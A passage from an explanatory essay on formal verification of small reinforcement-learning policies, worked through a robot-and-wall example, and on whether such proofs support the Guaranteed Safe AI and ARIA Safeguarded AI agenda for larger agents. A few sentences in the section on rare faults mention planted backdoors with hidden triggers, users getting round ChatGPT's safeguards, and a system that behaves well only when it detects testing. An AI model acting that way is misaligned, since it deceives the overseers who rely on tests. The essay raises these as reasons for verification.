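# What Multi-Step Proofs About Small Reinforcement-Learning Policies Say About the Safety of Learned Agents

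## What a multi-step proof about a learned policy states

Reinforcement learning produces a decision rule by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. When the program is a neural network, the method is called deep reinforcement learning, and it produces a DRL policy, a network that maps what an agent observes to its next action. Engineers have trained such policies to set the sending rate of internet traffic, pick the resolution of streamed video, and schedule jobs in computing clusters. The networks are small. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) lists thirteen such systems, with sizes from 20 neurons to about 1,500.

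No one can check a learned policy by reading it, because no one wrote its rule by hand. Testing finds faults, but a policy that passes ten thousand tests may still fail on the next input. In formal verification, software searches for a mathematical proof that a precise statement about a system holds for every input the statement covers. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, presented what was, to their knowledge, the first such framework for deep reinforcement learning. They wanted proofs about sequences of decisions, because each action an agent takes changes what it observes next. Such a proof gives a multi-step guarantee that a stated property holds over every run of several consecutive decisions that a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings allows.

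People can disagree about how much we can learn from such guarantees about the safety of learned agents in general, including the language-model agents of 2026. The guarantees may be a foundation to build on, nearly irrelevant to systems so much larger, or a good way to catch mistakes in what designers asked for. Choosing between these views requires knowing exactly what one proof contains, which a simple example with a robot, a wall and some arithmetic can show.

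### One decision

Most of these policies are feedforward networks, in which values pass through successive layers of neurons and never loop back. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). One neuron is enough to drive a robot. Let d be the robot's distance from a wall in metres, and let the robot move forward at each step by

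v = max(0, 0.5d − 0.5)

From 4 metres it moves 1.5, from 2 metres it moves 0.5, and at 1 metre or nearer it stands still.

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its input, and a condition Q on its output. Q normally describes behaviour the designer wants to rule out. The verifier looks for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. If there is one, it returns SAT ("satisfiable") and a concrete x. Otherwise it returns UNSAT. For the robot, if P is d > 0 and Q is v ≥ d, meaning that the robot moves at least as far as the wall, the result is UNSAT, because v is zero up to 1 metre and beyond that it is 0.5d − 0.5, which is always less than d. If P is instead 2 ≤ d ≤ 4 and Q is v > 1, the result is SAT, and d = 4 is one input that satisfies both conditions.

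Kazak and colleagues point out that verification differs from testing and simulation because an UNSAT result covers infinitely many inputs at once. The search is possible because a ReLU neuron has only two modes, on and off. Once the solver fixes the mode of every neuron, only linear arithmetic remains. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes, so in the worst case the search grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

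The UNSAT result on v ≥ d proves that no single command carries the robot into the wall. It does not prove that the robot never hits the wall, because the query leaves out anything else that moves the robot. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses this distinction in its classification of the field, which separates step-wise methods from multi-step methods.

### Many decisions in one query

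Now let the floor slope slightly, so that after each move the robot drifts up to 0.1 metres further towards the wall. The next distance is

d′ = d − v − w, with w anywhere from 0 to 0.1

and the robot starts somewhere between 2 and 4 metres out. Policy and environment now form a closed loop, each affecting the other's next step.

To turn "the robot does not collide" into a query, an engineer has to write down a transition system and a property. The state space is the set of situations the policy can face, here the values of d. A predicate I(x) is true of the initial states, where 2 ≤ d ≤ 4. The transition relation T(x, x′) is true when x′ can follow x in one step. It combines the network, which sets v, with the environment model, which here is just the bound on w. A predicate B(x) encodes the property and is true of the bad states, where d ≤ 0.

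Eliyahu and colleagues identify T as the hardest of these to define. In their example of an internet congestion controller, a state is a window of recent measurements, including packet loss and delay. After each decision, the oldest entry drops out and a new one comes in, so two successive states must agree on the measurements they share. The new entry depends partly on other people's traffic, so T must allow it to vary within limits.

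The way to search such a system over a fixed number of steps comes from hardware design. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced it in 1999, and it has the name bounded model checking. The query is

∃ x₀, …, xₖ : I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₀) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

In words, the question is whether any run begins in an initial state, makes k permitted steps, and contains a bad state. The number k is the horizon, which Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) call the verification depth in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*. Eliyahu and colleagues count states, while the formula above counts steps, so their k is one larger, and twelve steps of the robot would appear as k = 13.

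A network verifier handles only one network at a time, so checking a run of k steps involves placing k copies of the policy side by side and treating them as one large network with k sets of inputs. P then requires the first set to be an initial state, and each later set to follow from the one before it according to T, given the output of the earlier copy. Q requires at least one state to be bad. Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool, whiRL, that does this translation and passes the result to an existing verifier. It accepts only deterministic policies, and in practice the constraints must be linear or piecewise linear because most verifiers accept no other kind. The robot meets both conditions. Over twelve steps, its combined network has twelve neurons and at most 4,096 combinations of modes.

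Twelve steps can also be checked by hand. The next distance d′ increases with d and decreases with w, so starting at the nearest point and always applying the full drift gives the smallest possible distance at each step. The distance starts at 2 and falls to 1.4, 1.1 and 0.95 in the first three steps. The robot is then within 1 metre, so the neuron is off and only the drift reduces the distance, by 0.1 a step. The distance is 0.05 after the twelfth step and −0.05 after the thirteenth, so the query is UNSAT for k = 12 and SAT for k = 13.

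UNSAT at k = 12 means that no sequence of drifts can bring the robot to the wall within twelve steps from any starting point between 2 and 4 metres. The result does not cover step thirteen. SAT at k = 13 comes with a counterexample, the run just given, which an engineer can replay and study. Because the search stops at k, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, see finding errors as the method's strength. Users start with a small k and raise it until they find an error or the problem becomes too hard to solve. Kazak and colleagues report that runs of only two states were often enough to expose a fault in the policies they examined.

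How far to trust a counterexample depends on T. Suppose the drift comes from a draught and someone shuts the door after five steps, but the model still permits drift at every step. The model is then an over-approximation: it allows everything the real environment can do and possibly more. The twelve-step proof still holds, because the query covered every real run. But the counterexample with a collision at step thirteen is spurious, because the real robot never gets nearer than 0.75 metres, which is where the draught leaves it on the worst run.

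Eliyahu and colleagues choose this direction of error whenever the exact T is too complicated to write. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, loosen the model further by letting the user drop input fields that seem irrelevant. A proof that succeeds without those fields also holds with them. If the tool finds a spurious counterexample instead, it returns to the full query.

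### Runs of any length

If a system has finitely many states, a search of enough steps visits every state the system can reach, so searching further finds nothing new. Biere and colleagues call this number of steps the completeness threshold. The robot's distance can take infinitely many values, so counting states gives no such threshold, and a proof about runs of unlimited length needs another method.

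A proof that covers runs of any length can come from an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Without drift in the model, if the distance d is at least 1, then v = 0.5d − 0.5, and the next distance is 0.5d + 0.5, which is also at least 1. The robot starts at 2 metres or more, so d ≥ 1 holds at the start and after every step, and the robot never reaches the wall at distance 0. This proof needs only one copy of the network.

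Amir and colleagues describe an invariant as a partition of the states into two sets, the first containing all the initial states and the second all the bad states, with no transition from the first to the second. They note that no general procedure can find useful invariants in every case, and that the search is very difficult in practice. Their method is semi-automatic and relies on a person to mark the inputs or outputs to work on.

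With the drift restored, d ≥ 1 is no longer an invariant, since the robot can slide from exactly 1 metre to 0.9. Removing the max from the policy lets the robot reverse, because v = 0.5d − 0.5 can then be negative. The next distance is then at least 0.5d + 0.4, which is at least 0.8 whenever d is, so a robot that starts at least 0.8 metres away stays at least that far away forever, despite the drift. Below 1 metre, the robot backs away faster as it gets closer, and at 0.8 metres its retreat of 0.1 exactly cancels the worst drift.

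A property can hold in every run and still not be an inductive invariant. In a more exact model of the forward-only robot and the draught, the state includes a count of the steps so far, and drift occurs only in the first five. "d > 0" is then true in every run. But a robot at 0.05 metres with the door still open would go from a good state to a bad one in a single step. No run reaches that state, because the distance is still at least 0.75 metres when the door shuts. An induction proof must still cover it, because it starts from every state that satisfies the assumption, reachable or not. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) gives this as the reason why inductive proofs about ordinary software often fail.

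One remedy is to assume more. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, worked this out for circuits, and the method is now standard under the name k-induction. It consists of two queries. The base case is the bounded query above, which has to be UNSAT. The inductive step is

∃ x₀, …, xₖ : ¬B(x₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ₋₁) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ B(xₖ)

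The condition I(x₀) is absent, so the run may start anywhere. The solver searches for k consecutive good states followed by a bad one. If this query is also UNSAT, no run of any length reaches a bad state. The first bad state in a run would either fall within the first k steps, which the base case excludes, or directly follow k good states, which the inductive step excludes. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction.

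For the robot in the draught, the inductive-step query is SAT up to k = 5, where the run 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 uses all five draughty steps. At k = 6, the last step has to come after someone has shut the door, when nothing can push the robot into the wall. The query is then UNSAT, and the proof covers runs of any length.

A SAT result on the inductive step means only that the check was inconclusive for this k. It is not evidence of a collision, because the run may begin in a state that the system never reaches. Amir and colleagues therefore alternate the two methods, raising k each time, until bounded model checking finds a counterexample, k-induction finds a proof, or time runs out. This procedure would stop at k = 6 with a proof if the door closes after five steps, and at k = 13 with a collision if the drift is permanent.

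A stronger invariant can replace a larger k. For the robot in the draught, the condition "d exceeds all the drift still to come" holds at the start, when d is 2 and the remaining drift is 0.5. Every step preserves the condition, and it implies d > 0. By a theorem in *Interpolating Strong Induction* (2019), a k-inductive invariant that rules out the bad states exists exactly when an ordinary inductive invariant does. A larger k therefore does not make more safety properties provable in principle, but it is very useful when nobody can think of the right condition.

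Raising k is also not guaranteed to succeed eventually. Sheeran and colleagues guarantee success for finite systems by considering only runs that never visit the same state twice, since such runs must end in a finite system. The guarantee doesn't extend to quantities that vary continuously, because a run can then go on forever without repeating a state. For example, the robot without drift goes from 2 metres to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, always getting closer to 1 metre and never being at the same distance twice.

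### What the robot leaves open

A twelve-step proof covers twelve minutes if the robot decides once a minute, but only 1.2 seconds if it decides ten times a second. If an engineer stops at k = 12 because the next query takes too long, the UNSAT result is still correct, but the robot may hit the wall one step later. It therefore matters how long the run is and when an invariant can replace the fixed horizon. For one neuron, finding an invariant took a few lines of algebra. Extending the proof is much harder for a policy with hundreds of neurons, because each further step adds another copy of the whole network.

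The proof also assumes that drift is at most 0.1. If the true drift can reach 0.2, the robot's distance from the wall in the worst run goes 2, 1.3, 0.95, 0.75, and the robot hits the wall at step seven, within the twelve steps the proof covers. The theorem is still correct, but it assumes less drift than the robot can experience. The effect of such an error depends on the policy. If the largest drift is w, the reversing robot stays at least 1 − 2w metres from the wall, so it avoids a collision for any w below 0.5. An engineer who doubts the 0.1 bound can put a larger one into T, but this will produce spurious counterexamples.

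The property needs as much scrutiny as the model. Suppose the policy were v = 0, so that the robot never moves forward. Without drift it never collides, and the proof is trivial. With the drift of 0.1 it touches the wall on the twentieth step, after nineteen collision-free steps, which is still more than the robot that learned to approach manages. Presumably nobody wanted a robot that stands still, but the property "d ≤ 0 never happens" allows one. Biere and colleagues make the general point that a system can be correct only relative to its specification, and nobody can be certain that a specification captures what its author meant.

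The designer could add a requirement that the robot come within 1.5 metres of the wall at some point. This is a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens, whereas "no collision" is a safety property, which states that something bad never happens. The learned robot meets the new requirement within three steps from any permitted start, and the stationary robot without drift never meets it. The solver can check only the requirements it is given, so the designer again has to judge whether these two capture everything they wanted.

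Finally, the proof applies only to one network with one set of weights. Suppose a second round of training yields v = 0.5d, changing a single constant. The worst run becomes 2, 0.9, 0.35, 0.075, and the collision comes at step four. The earlier proof does not cover the new network, because its query included the old constant. An engineer can rerun the query on the new network, which takes negligible computation for one neuron.

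For other kinds of agents, there may be no query to rerun. An agentic AI system, today usually built around a large language model, pursues a task through many actions in software or in the world. It observes such things as web pages, files, error messages and people's requests, and its actions include writing and running code. A theorem about the robot does not extend to such a system. The method might extend, if someone can specify the states, transitions and bad outcomes. A lesson about behaviour might also extend, such as that a policy with no way to undo small disturbances will let them add up. The proof does not show that either one extends, so each needs its own evidence.

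## The view that such proofs are a foundation for safe agents

Some researchers expect the method to extend beyond small policies, and see these proofs as early examples of the evidence that developers should have to produce for any powerful AI system. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for this at length in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Clark Barrett, one of the paper's seventeen authors, also worked on the 2019 framework for verifying deep reinforcement learning. The paper's argument starts from a weakness of testing that affects both small and large networks.

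### Rare faults

A learned policy can act sensibly on almost every input and badly on a few, and training does not reveal which ones. If one input in a million triggers a fault, ten thousand random tests have a 99% chance of missing it, and a million tests have a 37% chance. A verifier that completes a search of the same range of inputs will find the fault, however rare it is.

There are reasons to expect such faults in AI systems. An attacker may plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that can be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing it. Ordinary weaknesses also survive long testing. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that evaluators examined ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A low failure rate on random tests offers little protection against people who search for inputs that make a system fail.

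Test results also stop applying when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate in those conditions is probably below one per million miles. But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them, and then the estimate no longer holds. Dalrymple and colleagues think designers should assume that inputs will shift like this, because powerful AI itself creates unprecedented situations. The worst case for a tester is a system that detects when it is being tested and behaves well only then.

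A proof avoids these problems as long as the bad input lies inside the range P that the query covers and the environment model allows for the new conditions. A network that behaves well only under test conditions fails the query, because P also contains inputs that look nothing like a test. However, somebody has to write P down. If a congestion controller reads a few numbers with known limits, P can contain every possible reading, but nobody has a formula that separates camera images of real streets from visual noise.

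Dalrymple and colleagues offer civil engineering as the precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later cut failures to below 0.4% per decade. They want developers of AI systems above some risk threshold to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and they doubt that developers can meet those standards through testing alone.

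### Policies that are the whole agent

Some agents are themselves small networks, so proofs about them don't have to be extrapolated to larger ones. Examples include the policies that researchers have verified for internet traffic, video streaming and job scheduling, and other fields have similar controllers. For some controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars, engineers have already written environment models by hand, which is feasible where they know or control the operating conditions.

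Safety guarantees can matter commercially, as they do for the electricity grid. *ARIA SAGEflex*, by the Power Systems Architecture Lab, describes an Oxford project on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many learned policies coordinate flexible electricity supply and demand. According to the lab, this approach is scalable, but system operators have not adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees. The project is supported by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body.

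This argument does not depend on language models. If the operator installs the verified network, the remaining doubts are about the environment model and the specification. Someone could accept the argument for grid controllers and still reject every broader claim for formal verification.

### Designing for proof

A designer's choices partly determine how hard a system is to verify. When the robot's policy had no max function and the robot could reverse, a proof about runs of any length needed only one copy of the network. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, three researchers in formal methods, built an agenda for "verified AI" around such choices, and Dalrymple and colleagues include it in their own family of approaches. Seshia and colleagues name five challenges and propose three design principles for each. Their running example is a car with automatic emergency braking, in which a neural network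 detects objects in camera images and a controller applies the brakes.

One challenge is modelling the environment. A model that lets other drivers do anything would make an accident possible in every situation, so the verifier would return many spurious counterexamples. Seshia and his co-authors propose using probabilities where they can be estimated and unrestricted ranges elsewhere. They would also have an algorithm find the weakest assumptions under which the proof succeeds, so that the car can monitor those assumptions on the road and react when one fails. They would build models of human drivers from data, including experiments in driving simulators, and the car would update those models as it drives.

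Writing the specification is just as awkward, because no one can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. The proposed remedy is to specify the whole system first. The engineer requires the car to keep a minimum distance from every object, then derives what the camera network must get right. The specification can combine yes-or-no requirements with numerical objectives, and algorithms can infer parts of it from data or human demonstrations.

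The learned component is also hard to verify. There are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible images of 1,000 by 600 pixels with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value. The networks in the braking example had up to 60 million parameters. Some systems also keep learning after deployment, so the system being verified changes. The agenda calls for automatic abstraction, in which software replaces the network with a simpler, easier-to-analyse model, and for models of the network in its context, so that engineers can verify properties that matter for driving.

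The other two challenges are computing power and construction. Faster engines for automated reasoning would help, but a large system also needs compositional proofs, in which engineers verify parts separately and combine the results. Each part then needs its own specification, which may be as hard to write as a definition of "pedestrian". As for construction, designers could build systems to be correct from the start, by synthesising them from a specification and adding safeguards that act at run time. Seshia and his co-authors considered such methods promising but still at an early stage.

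### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues generalise the structure of these proofs to AI systems of any capability. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the robot example, the world model was the equation for the next distance with its bound on drift, the specification was the requirement that the distance stay above zero, and the verifier was the solver.

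A verifier needs a world model to guarantee anything about outcomes. Without one, it can only relate inputs to outputs, as in the query that showed no single command carries the robot into the wall. The model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them. It also has to handle Bayesian uncertainty, where probabilities are available, such as the failure rate of a sensor. When they aren't available, which is called Knightian uncertainty, the model allows a range of possibilities, as the robot's model did with drift from 0 to 0.1 metres.

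Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much assurance they give. Level 0 has no explicit model. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, Level 2 is a machine-learned causal model that people can test, Level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 is a model proved to be a sound abstraction of physical laws. At Level 5 the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. One system can combine levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

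People are difficult to include in any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest giving each person a set of permitted behaviours and having the verifier check them all. This keeps the guarantee valid, but as the emergency-braking example shows, a set wide enough to be safe may include behaviour that causes an accident no policy could prevent.

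Unlike a reward function, a specification must be possible to satisfy completely. "Never touch the wall" qualifies, but "go as fast as possible" does not, because a policy could always go faster. Dalrymple and colleagues want this limit in order to relieve optimisation pressure. They also rank specifications from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want. The robot's requirement belongs at Level 3, which covers hand-written specifications for limited properties. They concede that a rule such as "never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, since whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world and "harm" has disputed borderline cases. They would also like collective deliberation to determine the acceptable level of risk.

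At best, the verifier proves that the system always meets the specification. If it cannot prove this, it may prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or compute an estimate of such a limit that converges as computing power grows.

The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. Suppose a policy provably satisfies its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy should satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least

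(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this gives 98.8% for twelve steps but only 37% for a thousand. A long horizon therefore needs a very accurate model, even if the proof is perfect.

Some critics think the world is too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate modelling is possible. The first reply is a convincing reason to write assumptions down. The second is weaker, because a guarantee is only as trustworthy as the world model behind it, and a capable system's knowledge of the world might be stored in a network that no human can audit.

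### What the verifier would check

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for proving theorems about the weights of a giant neural network, but they also allow the verifier to check only the AI's output. For example, a powerful AI system might design a much smaller policy to control a power grid, and the verifier would check that policy. The designing system could remain uninterpretable, since the guarantee does not depend on where the policy came from. In an online discussion of an earlier version of his plan, Dalrymple likewise described the object under test as a "proposed policy network", which would stay contained unless the proof justified confidence in it.

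ARIA's *Funded projects* also describes the intended certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller combined with a world model satisfies its specification. The closed loop in the robot example is such a combination, so a multi-step proof about a policy network is a small-scale version of the proofs the plan requires.

If the plan works, the AI that designs the policy can be any size, because the verifier has to handle only the policy and the world model. Both might still be far larger than anything researchers have verified so far. The guarantee would cover only what passes through the verifier, so it would not cover a language model that people use directly as an assistant or a coding agent.

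The division of labour relies on the fact that checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for ARIA's programme of that name, puts particular hope in neural certificates for learned controllers. A certificate here is a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the desired property. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system settles. For the robot without drift, V = d − 1 is such a function, because

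d′ − 1 = 0.5(d − 1)

V starts positive and halves at each step, so, as with an invariant, checking one step settles runs of any length.

A similar tool, called a supermartingale certificate, applies to systems with random disturbances. Suppose V is never negative and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If V starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 in every bad state, the chance of ever reaching a bad state is at most 1%. A suitable V is hard to guess for a complicated neural controller, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as V. A checker then has to confirm that this network meets the conditions in every relevant state, not just in the states used for training.

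### Coarse-graining and sound bounds

In the online discussion, a critic doubted that such checking was feasible even in principle. Some existing tools query the policy state by state to build a table of transitions, then analyse the table. With a world model of realistic size, the table would be too large to build in full. An engineer could stop when the budget ran out, leaving some states and actions unexamined, or could use coarse-graining, which merges many states into one and makes the result depend on how good the merging is. The critic argued that either way, precision is lost before the formal verification begins.

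Dalrymple agreed with much of this. He expected verifying real systems to involve coarse-graining, done mostly by machine learning, and a trade-off between computing time and the tightness of the bounds. But he maintained that even for a model with uncountably many states, a finite computation can yield a sound bound on probability, one that may overstate the risk in the model but never understates it.

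Suppose, for example, that the forward-only robot starts 1 metre from the wall, where its neuron is off, and that at each step the floor shifts it 0.1 metres towards the wall with probability one half. It cannot reach the wall in three steps, so the true risk is zero.

The verifier can merge the distances into two cells, one from 1 metre down to 0.5 and the other from 0.5 down to the wall. A robot at 0.55 metres crosses into the nearer cell with probability 0.5, and a robot at 0.95 cannot cross. The merged model gives only a range of 0 to 0.5 for the probability of crossing, so the verifier has to assume 0.5. Reaching the wall takes two crossings in three steps, so the bound on the risk is 50%. With four cells of 0.25 metres each, reaching the wall takes four crossings. Three steps allow at most three, so the bound drops to zero.

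Both bounds are sound, but an engineer could use only the second. Dalrymple argued that if a bound is too loose, the policy stays contained, so the loose bound reduces usefulness but not safety. This answers the objection that coarse-graining must make a guarantee unsound, but it leaves open whether the bounds for an interesting system would ever be tight enough to release a policy. Dalrymple did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He was counting on powerful AI to guide the search for proofs, and he thought the hardest part would be a framework for building world models out of smaller ones.

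### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

ARIA has backed this line of work with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to demonstrate the complete workflow in fields such as energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare. It also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", systems that release an AI's output once it passes verification.

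The programme has since given up large parts of that plan. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop specialised machine learning, but Dalrymple stopped the selection process. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the necessary capabilities would arrive without the programme's help. ARIA moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

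ARIA then cancelled the second round of its applications in physical systems and shifted the focus to cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA says it did so because AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser. Ammann adds that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely.

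ARIA's reported results for physical systems are mostly groundwork. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising applications. Neither the programme page nor Ammann's plan reports a learned controller with a completed safety proof. The research closest to DRL policies continues in the theory projects, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents and one at Birmingham on supermartingale certificates.

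The evidence that AI can reduce the work needed for proofs comes from ordinary software. In its call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) says that the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. It also cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications on which off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind used AI agents in a four-week project to prove cryptographic guarantees for parts of the Signal messaging protocol.

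These results support the expectation that AI will take over much of the work of finding proofs. They are weaker evidence about learned policies, because a proof can follow a program's named parts, which a trained network lacks. Ammann writes that a direct proof that a neural controller keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, so she turns to certificates. She describes much of the programme as a set of bets, and expects its most consequential applications to come from other people after it has ended.

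The next test will be on software. ARIA has offered £20 million for teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, and for a separate team to attack them in eight-week cycles. It included the attackers because a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may leave out real attacks. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page that it will name the first successful teams "in the coming months".

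## The view that they say little about agentic AI

Sceptics accept that a multi-step proof is valid mathematics. They doubt that anyone can write a useful one for an agent that runs code, talks to people and acts on the internet, because nobody can describe that agent's surroundings as precisely as an engineer can describe a floor and a wall. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of Dalrymple and colleagues' plan, singles out two critiques as the most substantive. Andrew Dickson made one in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the other in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Both were answering proposals for powerful AI, not research on small policies, and they dispute the hope of building on the existing proofs rather than the proofs themselves.

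### A correct program and a safe outcome

Dickson argues that people can prove theorems about systems of symbols with complete rules, and that the physical world is not such a system. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that internal bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They proved nothing about the landing, and a short circuit could still have stopped the software. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

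A multi-step proof covers more than the rover's did, because the query includes an environment model. Dickson's objection then applies to that model. He thinks that for most of the AI threats that worry people, nobody has the rules or the starting data for such a model. In his view, proving that a virus with a given genome is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered a single simplified cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data are just as far out of reach. Google scientists' map of about a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes. Dickson concludes that guarantees about AI in the physical world will, at best, concern rough approximations over short periods.

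In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) made a similar case about the agent's actions. A rule for an agent can refer only to what the agent observes and does, but people care about what happens afterwards. Deriving rules from desired outcomes requires a model of the world, and Jilk thinks a guarantee would require a complete one. Physics is unfinished, chaotic systems can't be predicted far ahead, and models of human psychology are far worse than those of physics. He imagines an agent with an inner component that can output only "good" or "bad". A developer can easily prove that this component always outputs "good", and so that the agent's intentions are good in this sense, without proving anything about what the rest of the agent does.

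But a proof can sometimes bound an outcome without predicting it in detail. Steve Omohundro, who wrote one of the proposals Dickson criticises with Max Tegmark, gave an example in the online discussion of the essay. A mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k obeys m·d²x/dt² = −kx, where x is its distance from rest. An engineer could simulate the motion moment by moment, or could prove that the energy

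E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, where v is the speed. It follows that x never exceeds √(2E/k) in either direction, however long the mass oscillates. Another participant doubted that such neat simplifications exist for complex minds built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems would be hard to predict, but maintained that people could impose constraints on them and prove that they stay within those constraints.

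Jilk's demand for a complete physical model is therefore too strong. The robot's proof required only that the drift never exceed 0.1 metres, whatever its cause. A proof needs bounds that hold in practice, and the dispute is whether anyone can supply useful ones where people and open computer networks are involved.

Martinez Suñe, another participant, objected that Dickson had attacked a promise of zero failures, whereas the Guaranteed Safe AI approach requires a bound on the probability of failure. Dickson replied that only a bound very close to zero is interesting, because an adversary will look for whatever weakness remains. A DNA synthesiser that makes a pathogen 1% of the time, for example, is not safe. He added that even a 50% guarantee would probably need almost as detailed a model as a near-certain one. The earlier example of merging the robot's distances into cells supports this point,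 because the loose and tight bounds both relied on the same model of the floor.

Dickson also claimed that no engineered system in the physical world has a guarantee of this kind. A participant offered ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, as a counterexample. Researchers published a formal verification of it in 2015, and the US aviation regulator has since deployed it. Another participant read that work and found that the researchers had verified only part of the problem. They had assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the system's instructions and have no mechanical faults, and they used simulation for many of the issues the proof attempt uncovered. ACAS X shows that engineers can prove useful things about moving objects, but that they may have to assume a lot to do so, even for a task as well defined as keeping two aircraft apart.

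### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds has spent years on related tools, including Hypothesis, a Python library he maintained that searches for inputs that break a stated property. He estimates that a million developers use it. He supports formal verification as one part of a portfolio of methods but complains that many papers claim too much for it. He stresses that he speaks only for himself.

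He argues first that model weights are intractable. Even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also store the parameters as rounded numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact may not apply to the program that runs. For a small policy, an engineer can often deal with rounding by leaving a margin. In the worst case, the robot was still 0.05 metres from the wall after twelve steps. Its rule never magnifies a small difference in distance, so an error of a millionth of a metre at each step would add up to at most twelve millionths. The engineer could add the error to the bound on drift. A network with billions of parameters performs far more rounded operations, and its outputs may have no comparable margin.

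Dalrymple and colleagues have the verifier check an AI's output, rather than its weights, against a world model and a specification. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why each would or would not be a problem.

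An engineer would use threat modelling to set the robot's drift bound, by asking what could push the robot and how hard. But the engineer would need a calculation, not just a list of threats, to find that a collision first becomes possible at step thirteen. The two methods therefore complement each other when a few equations describe the environment. For an agent that reads email and runs code, a list of threats may be all that anyone can write, and in that case Hatfield-Dodds's advice seems sound.

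He also considers the proposal that AI should write formally verified software, which he likes but does not accept as a substitute for work on AI safety. Ordinary software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will still use learned systems for them. A tool can also easily become an agent if a user repeatedly asks it for the best next action and sends each answer to a robot.

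Omohundro was more hopeful that people could often distil a capable AI's behaviour on one task into simple code with provable properties. If so, it matters how much useful work people can distil this way. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what fraction of economically valuable work AI would cover if people used it only where they could formally verify its work.

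### Protecting infrastructure instead of proving an AGI safe

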